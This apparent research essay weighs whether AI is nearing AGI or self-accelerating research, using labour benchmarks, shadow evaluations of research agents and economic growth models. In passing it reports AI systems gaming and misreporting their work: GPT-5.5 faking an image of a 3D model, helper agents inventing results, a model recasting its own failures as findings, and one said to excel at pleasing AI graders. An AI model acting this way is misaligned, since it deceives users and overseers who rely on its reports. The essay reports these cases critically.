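When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent successfully completed 6 of its 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results of 4.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, a sixfold increase in less than a year, but still failed on five out of six.

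Some of the increase came from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour for each project and little useful software. The newest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times as much as the other models, because it costs more to run. But better conditions can't explain the whole increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4 percent.

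The index covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to people, physical labour or a long wait for results. Evaluators also have to be able to see or hear the results easily, so the index leaves out most server-side programming and leans towards design, video and audio, where models are weaker than at text. Brand and Burnham's comparison of three benchmarks shows how much a benchmark's results depend on the work it includes.

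| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and audio | 29 hours | 4% |

Someone could have used that month's results to argue that AI matched professionals on three quarters of their tasks or on hardly any. In all three benchmarks, the AI receives complete instructions and submits its work once. In real jobs, clients change their minds, and offices have policies and history that nobody writes into the brief. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even AI with very high scores would not replace professionals, but would shift their work to delegating and checking.

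The Center for AI Safety also looked for a time horizon in the results and didn't find one, because models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons describe software tasks fairly well, but this result is a good reason not to apply them to work in general.

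### Projects with unclear goals

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks closer to an ordinary office job, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the criteria. But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean they could do 65 percent of the work.

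Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

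Mollick found similar weaknesses in the newer Fable 5.2. He asked it to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper about it. It chose a clever one, whether lower registration fees lead people to start more companies, and found that registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis after every criticism and never cut anything. He had also asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, but it never did, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

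Mollick also asked for an enjoyable website about a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull. The model fixed the problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it hadn't noticed them itself. Mollick admits it can be hard to tell whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to explain what he wanted, though a good human assistant would probably have asked what he meant.

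Newer models aren't always better at working out what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at this, a problem he had thought was over. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. This is one blogger's impression, although he reports that most of the feedback was negative too. If he is right, training on automatically graded tasks might make this weakness worse.

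Automatic marking also makes progress hard to measure. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, nearly three times the 6.3 percent that human evaluators gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D bathroom model, when the model itself was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which current AI systems do poorly. The judge still ranked the models correctly, so AI marking is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how close they are to human standards.

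### Reliability

Employers also need AI to succeed consistently. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's software tasks was about one eleventh as long at 80 percent success as at 50 percent. If both horizons keep doubling every 89 to 131 days, the 80 percent horizon will reach any given length about ten to fifteen months after the 50 percent horizon does. Models are getting more reliable at tasks of a fixed length, but the longest tasks they can sometimes complete are still much longer than those they can complete dependably.

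IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a different measure that OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra. On a test of finding the right figures in spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly in all five independent attempts. Its accuracy in a single attempt would be about 91 percent if every question were equally hard (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62), but only 62.5 percent if it always missed the remaining questions.

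Random errors are easy to reduce, because a company can run the model several times and take the most common answer. This doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about as much work as raising it from 90 to 99 percent, a lesson he drew from his years on self-driving cars at Tesla.

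### Learning on the job

Current models also lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills and knowledge while in use. Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares an AI system to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The numbers inside a model normally stay fixed once training ends. A model can use its context, the text and images currently available to it, but it keeps nothing when that context is gone.

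Developers work around this by having models write notes and look them up later. The method works well within a single project. Latent.Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one long run. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system, which required retaining important information from one day to the next.

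Written notes are a poor substitute for skill. Dwarkesh Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Developers can also retrain a model on its experience, but new training tends to overwrite older abilities, and they would have to test the model again.

It is hard to tell whether this gap is closing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing memories, but they tested the model rather than the best system one could build around it with notes and search. A better test would be to have an AI system do the same job for three months, then compare its work with that of a fresh copy given only the written instructions. If the two did equally well, Bostrom's remark would still hold.

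Sample efficiency, the amount of experience a system needs to learn something, is even harder to measure. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models of the time had from text. He was arguing that text alone isn't enough, but his calculation also suggests that children need more data than a count of words implies.

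Trained models can learn some things very quickly within one session, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but this comes after an enormous amount of training. Evolution and childhood also prepare people to learn, and nobody agrees on how to count that preparation. Leading companies publish little about how much data they use, so outsiders can't tell how fast this gap is shrinking, if it is.

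### Robots

For decades, physical skill was one of AI's clearest weaknesses. Results on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, suggest that this is changing rapidly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, scored 27.6 percent and 29.8 percent. About two months later, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic also published a video of Fable 5.2 controlling physical robots as they unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and the company claims improvement even on tasks the model had never trained for.

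Companies choose which videos to show, though, and simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones. The jump is good evidence that general models can learn to control robots, but not that they can do a plumber's job. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their definition, but it matters a great deal under OpenAI's because much valuable work is physical.

### Is AGI already here?

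The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, says that AGI "is certainly here". His best evidence is that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. He grants that people are still better at some mental tasks, but thinks these advantages disappear almost as fast as anyone identifies them. He also quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to Fable 5 for an hour and then to your ten smartest friends, and asking yourself who is smarter.

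Sosin's test favours language models because an hour of conversation rewards wide knowledge and quick answers, which are their strengths. It doesn't show whether a model would recall the conversation a week later or detect that a report it wrote is three times too long. The results of the Remote Labor Index and of Epoch AI's own tests make it hard to argue that AGI, as OpenAI defines it, has arrived.

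Marcus denies that it has. In The Week, he cites as evidence what he calls the "Klarna Effect", after a payments company, in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff, then quietly hire people again. A few such cases show that some managers expected too much of AI, but not how common the pattern is or whether the same companies would succeed with newer models.

LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He argues that general intelligence requires planning, lasting memory and an internal model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions, and that predicting text won't produce these. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Fable 5.2's results with robots count against his view, because it outperformed most systems built specifically for robotics. His point about memory is stronger. In the same October 2025 interview, Karpathy said AI agents couldn't yet do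 an employee's work, partly because they lacked continual learning, used computers poorly and had a poor grasp of images and sound. Judging by the Remote Labor Index, models have since improved markedly at using computers and at visual work, but the lack of continual learning remains an obstacle.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney quoted in The Week, reject the question. They say there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. The uneven results of the Remote Labor Index support their view. But AI and people can still be compared. Hendrycks and colleagues measure ten abilities separately, and the Epoch Capabilities Index can summarise many benchmarks with one number per model because those abilities tend to improve together. Unevenness would also matter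 less if AI passed people at nearly everything, since no weighting of the tasks would then put people ahead.

If current trends continue, AI will probably meet these definitions at different times. Mollick's may come first, since it concerns individual tasks on a computer, and the main obstacles he describes are taste and judgement. OpenAI's also requires systems that can work for long periods without supervision, so reliability matters much more. No system can score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition until it can store lasting memories, however good it becomes at everything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition will probably be met last, because the date depends on the non-physical occupation in which AI progresses most slowly.

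## Do the remaining weaknesses stand in the way of automated AI research?

An intelligence explosion could begin before AI meets any of these definitions, because it depends on AI being good at AI research. A system that can't transcribe music or edit a video might still invent a better training method, so a weakness matters here only if it slows down AI research.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* sets out the optimistic premise that AI research consists largely of finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the programs through which people use a model. Much of that work is software engineering. The piece assumes this without arguing for it. If it is true, AI systems may be close to automating the field, since programming is one of the things they do best. But if progress also depends on choosing which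 experiments deserve weeks of computing time, programming skill may not be enough.

### Narrow and broad capability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the premise more precise by distinguishing narrow AI capability, the ability to help find better algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to do useful work in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on broad capability. In principle, AI systems could keep improving at AI-research benchmarks without improving much at anything else.

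Broad capability also accelerates only if enough of each gain in software efficiency carries over to it. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow 15 percent faster, as in the fast case of the growth equation, but reduces the share that carries over by 19 percent. Since 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93, broad capability grows about 7 percent more slowly after each doubling, even as software efficiency grows faster.

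Cunningham and colleagues think the carry-over could shrink in this way if other fields lack the data AI needs to learn them, but they call the clean split a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration might well cover many tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and could later spread to harder ones.

If they are right, an AI system's failures at video editing or office graphics are poor evidence about whether the loop can start. But a loop that stayed narrow wouldn't produce a singularity in Thorstad's sense, because his definition requires machines with far greater general intelligence than people.

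### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered million-dollar prizes.

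Toby Ord objects that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a million-dollar problem without those abilities, and he thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so the invention of group theory was worth more to them than the answer to any one conjecture. AI companies mainly want a method for training a better model, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Answering thousands of small questions could therefore be very valuable to them, even though it adds little to mathematics.

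His example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across long texts. A system that tried every combination of known ideas might have found it. But we know only in hindsight which combination mattered. In 2015 the system would have had a great many to try, each needing its own training run.

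AI research differs from mathematics mainly in that its results are harder to check. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, a program can check it with little computation and near certainty. To check a new training method, researchers have to train a model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Good ideas can also look bad at first. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel noted that Copernicus's model of the solar system made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older one. It survived through a kind of judgement that, in Patel's view, nobody understands well enough to train into a machine. AI experiments give answers far sooner than astronomy did, but a new method may still perform worse than an old one that researchers have spent years tuning.

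Cindy Wu raised a different objection on X. Before an AI can improve on a measure of progress, someone has to define it, and she considers that definition most of the work of building AGI. An AI that optimises a poor measure will find ways to raise the score without getting better at what people want. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist. For pretraining, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They can also count the open mathematical problems it solves, or time how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

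The first of these has guided pretraining for years. The last illustrates Wu's concern. Even a sound measure can stop being informative long before AI has the general ability it was meant to track. GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back its work on every office task.

Patel has better evidence that improvements spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, but both proved useful far more widely. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which takes no expertise outside machine learning.

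Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. In his interview *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls once asking Sanderson, who makes 3Blue1Brown's mathematics videos, whether an AI that won olympiad gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson predicted that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right. Mastering mathematics didn't bring AI mastery of everything else, so it doesn't guarantee that AI will master AI research either.

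### How well have outsiders checked the mathematics?

Outside checks on these results vary a lot. In 2025 the olympiad's own graders confirmed the gold-medal score of Google DeepMind's system, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions. A counterexample is easy to verify. To check the one reported for the Jacobian conjecture, anyone with algebra software can calculate one determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output.

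The Navier–Stokes solution is OpenAI's own claim, and the Clay Mathematics Institute won't be able to endorse it soon. Its rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

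Patel's comparison would hold even if some of these proofs failed, because AI's progress from arithmetic to olympiad gold is well established. His claim that AI has passed the best mathematicians at solving well-defined problems depends much more on the recent announcements. Companies also tend to announce successes, so outsiders rarely learn how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

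### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the part of research that can't be checked automatically. In most earlier tests, an agent had to improve a numerical score. In a few, researchers sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers, whose verdicts are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

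Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good, still unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers control by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was about how to raise an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

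Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credit, more credit for running experiments on graphics chips, and full web access. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues extended the five-day deadline to six days when both agents submitted papers that fell short of their own targets.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The graders liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, but firmly rejected both papers.

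| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Share of model credit spent | just over a third | about 40% |
| References, compared with the original paper | 16 against 52 | 36 against 69 |

Both agents gave up on good ideas too early. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped it when the test failed. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper claiming that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

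Criticism didn't help much. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Either agent could have had a new helper agent start over, but neither abandoned its approach. One outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

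They also managed their time badly and neglected instructions. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, with most of its credit unspent. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues sort all these errors into five kinds: poor judgement of what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and gradual neglect of instructions.

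The agents were mostly honest. Helper agents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Seven of the eleven collaborators had expected the agents to pick out flattering results, but the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the data contradicted them.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the accuracy-alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to check whether the software around the model was at fault. The agent made most of the same mistakes. This time it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for a large test of the best one. It did find a real-world dataset, which was an improvement.

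Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that a runaway is imminent, and they published the graders' reviews so that others can check their interpretation. They released detailed agent logs only for the personality project, because the other original paper isn't public yet.

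The models tested are a bigger limitation. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's abilities in advanced AI research, and both companies have released better models since. Epoch AI found similar errors of judgement in two of those, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the weakness probably remains. But nobody has publicly repeated the six-day test with them.

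Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress comes from research on open questions and how much from steadily improving results on well-defined measures. If Patel is right that most of it comes from the latter, an AI could fail every shadow evaluation and still greatly speed up the field.

### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic rated the work using its own models, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. According to Naam, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the tasks in the same data but completes none fully autonomously.

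OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

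OpenAI's chart of real research tasks looks much less impressive. Naam reads it as showing that the models succeeded without help 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that their results in July were no better than their results for January through July as a whole. On METR's software tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on three-hour tasks, which are twelve times as long. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

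He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The chart may also understate what the models can do alone, because when a researcher steps in early, a task the model might have finished alone counts as assisted. The 80 percent standard is also strict. If OpenAI's models showed the same elevenfold gap between task lengths at 80 and 50 percent success as Claude Opus 4.5 did on METR's tasks, they would complete without help half of all research tasks lasting nearly three hours. This would fit OpenAI's description of an intern that sometimes finishes half a day's work alone but needs supervision.

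METR's study of Anthropic likewise found that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously. But in its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

### Which weaknesses matter?

Poor judgement about what to try is probably the most serious obstacle. As long as people have to decide what to try, their time limits the number of useful agents. Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. A project that needs a supervisor's decision once a week at human speed would then need about ten decisions every working day. If each decision takes six minutes, each agent takes up an hour of a supervisor's day, so a supervisor can direct eight agents and a company with 1,000 researchers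 can direct 8,000. Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate for a fully automated workforce is 2 million. Faster agents wouldn't raise the limit, because they would need decisions more often.

Research also takes persistence, and the evidence on whether AI has it seems contradictory. Patel says AI is incredibly persistent, and OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, but the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on promising ideas within hours. The most likely explanation is that an agent can tell it hasn't finished when its goal is precise, but not when the project is open-ended. If so, AI will be persistent in the parts of research that have a clear measure of success and may quit too early in the rest.

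Automated research also depends on honest checking, since an error in one model's experiments can end up in the design of the next. The shadow evaluations are encouraging on this point, but GPT-6 Astra misread an experiment at Epoch AI and GPT-5.5 faked a picture. If people have to recheck every result, their time will again limit the pace of research.

Several other weaknesses hardly matter for automated AI research. An AI researcher doesn't need to handle physical tools, recognise an impossible event in a video or design an attractive website. Mistakes on trick questions about melting ice matter only if they come from a habit of accepting false premises. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this habit is related to the agents' failure to rethink their projects. Ordinary software can enforce page limits and restart an agent that stops early. The lack of continual learning is harder to judge,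 because notes and regular new models may make up for much of it.

Judgement might improve quickly if AI can learn to recognise good research, because a reliable AI reviewer could provide the score that reinforcement learning needs, much as proof checkers do in mathematics. The AI reviewers rejected nearly all the agents' drafts, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A better test would give AI reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers to tell apart.

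## Would an explosion in AI capability change everything at once?

If AI overcame these weaknesses and AI research became self-accelerating, the immediate result would be much better AI systems running in data centres. A full singularity also requires life outside the data centres to change abruptly, and many people who predict a singularity assume this without defending it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* sets out Kurzweil's argument that self-improving AI should make incomes rise faster and faster. In his account, self-improving AI speeds up technical improvement, which is the main source of growth in labour productivity, and productivity growth is the main source of income growth. The step from better AI to improvement in everything people need is doubtful, because a better model doesn't build houses or sit with patients.

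Computing power has already grown enormously without transforming the economy all at once. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay by Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation used earlier. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the 1870s, a period that also included electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. This is a good reason to doubt that a spectacular technology must speed up the whole economy. But none of those inventions could do all of a person's work, so we can't tell from this history what would happen if one could.

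### Why adoption takes time

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI's effects will be delayed in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will probably affect society through the same slow process as earlier technologies. They don't mean that the effects will be minor, and they compare AI with the industrial revolution.

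AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by Narayanan, divides the route from new AI capabilities to wider change into four stages, each with its own pace. In software engineering, the first stage is better language models, and the second is products built on them, such as coding agents. In the third, early adopters learn to use the products well. In the fourth, whole organisations and industries reorganise around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software. If it happens, companies might write their own programs instead of buying them, and software companies might become unnecessary.

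His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came once they put power wherever they needed it and arranged the building around an assembly line, which also meant training and hiring workers differently. Owners took 40 years to work this out.

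In the same talk, Narayanan says his framework applies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. This concession is important because his forecast assumes there won't be an intelligence explosion, so it can't be evidence against one. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is easier to defend, since a hospital wouldn't reorganise itself overnight because a much better model came out.

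### How slow tasks limit the whole economy

Even instant adoption might not make output explode, because the bottleneck argument about research also applies to the whole economy. Suppose every unit of output takes one hour of desk work and two hours of hands-on work. With 300 hours of labour, people produce 100 units. If AI makes desk work ten times as fast, and people spend the saved time on hands-on work, they produce about 143 units. Even if desk work takes no time, they can't produce more than 150. If the desk workers can't do hands-on work, output stays at 100.

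A real economy is more flexible. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between different tasks instead of between labour and compute. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely productive, GDP grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

as long as σ is below 1. The table applies the formula to three cases. Jones and Tonetti consider 0.3 the most realistic value of σ.

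| Work that becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | Growth factor if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All desk work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the output of all other work fixed, as if everyone AI replaced stayed idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and were equally productive there, free desk work would still raise GDP only once, but by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 1.19.

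Sectors that improve slowly also take up more of the economy as the others improve. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that cheap televisions and food are poor substitutes for health care and education. These services have been hard to make more efficient, so people spend a growing share of their income on them, which holds back overall growth.

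Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation gradually spreads and helps people find new ideas. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. The second simulation starts with an economy already growing at 4.2 percent, about twice the historical rate.

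The evidence behind the simulations is thin. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They find that in American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

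### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to check whether an economic singularity is approaching, which he defines as growth above 20 percent a year, fast enough to double output in less than four years. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) argues that the outcome depends on how easily computers, software and other "information capital" can replace other inputs to production. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures this ease, is above 1, production relies more and more on the fastest-improving input, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, the slowly improving inputs eventually limit growth.

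Even in the favourable case, the acceleration can take a long time. In one of his simulations, where capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth explodes only after about 70 years.

He applied six tests to American data that ended around 2015.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Unclear, because the elasticity is close to 1 |
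| Is productivity growth rising? | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but a singularity is about 100 years away at that pace |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but a singularity is more than 100 years away |
| Do industries outside information technology show hidden productivity growth? | No |

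Nordhaus still concluded in the final version, published in 2021, that the singularity wasn't near. His third test can be roughly updated with figures from Jones and Tonetti, who put capital's share of income in American business at 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023, a rise of about 0.4 points a year. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent when the share reaches about 80 percent. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2120, slightly later than he projected.

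Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* argues that AI has advanced so fast since 2021 that economists need to keep monitoring for signs of a singularity and reconsider which signs to watch. Its tracker follows direct measures of economic impact.

These tests are better at ruling out a singularity that builds slowly than one that begins inside a few AI companies, because software could improve a thousandfold before capital's share of national income changed noticeably. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant also objects that he relies on a fairly short period of data and a very specific model of technological change.

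The first test may also be less decisive than he thought. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which output becomes infinite in finite time even though tasks can't easily replace one another. Machines learn from accumulating data until they can take over the tasks, and investment in more machines produces more data. So a low elasticity measured while people still do many tasks doesn't guarantee that growth will stay limited.

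### What has changed so far

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that quality-adjusted American AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. The wider economy has not grown at anything like that rate. Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that most people now use AI every day, but they still commute, sit in front of computers and collect their pay much as before. He describes recent productivity growth as decent but not amazing, and sees no significant disruption to employment.

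Others think the gains have started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a claim that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In this theory, productivity is held down while companies spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, and the benefits come later. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so one good year is weak evidence of a lasting change, and it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

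Software development offers more detailed evidence. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. Those who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, the bundles of changes saved to a project. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that others can use.

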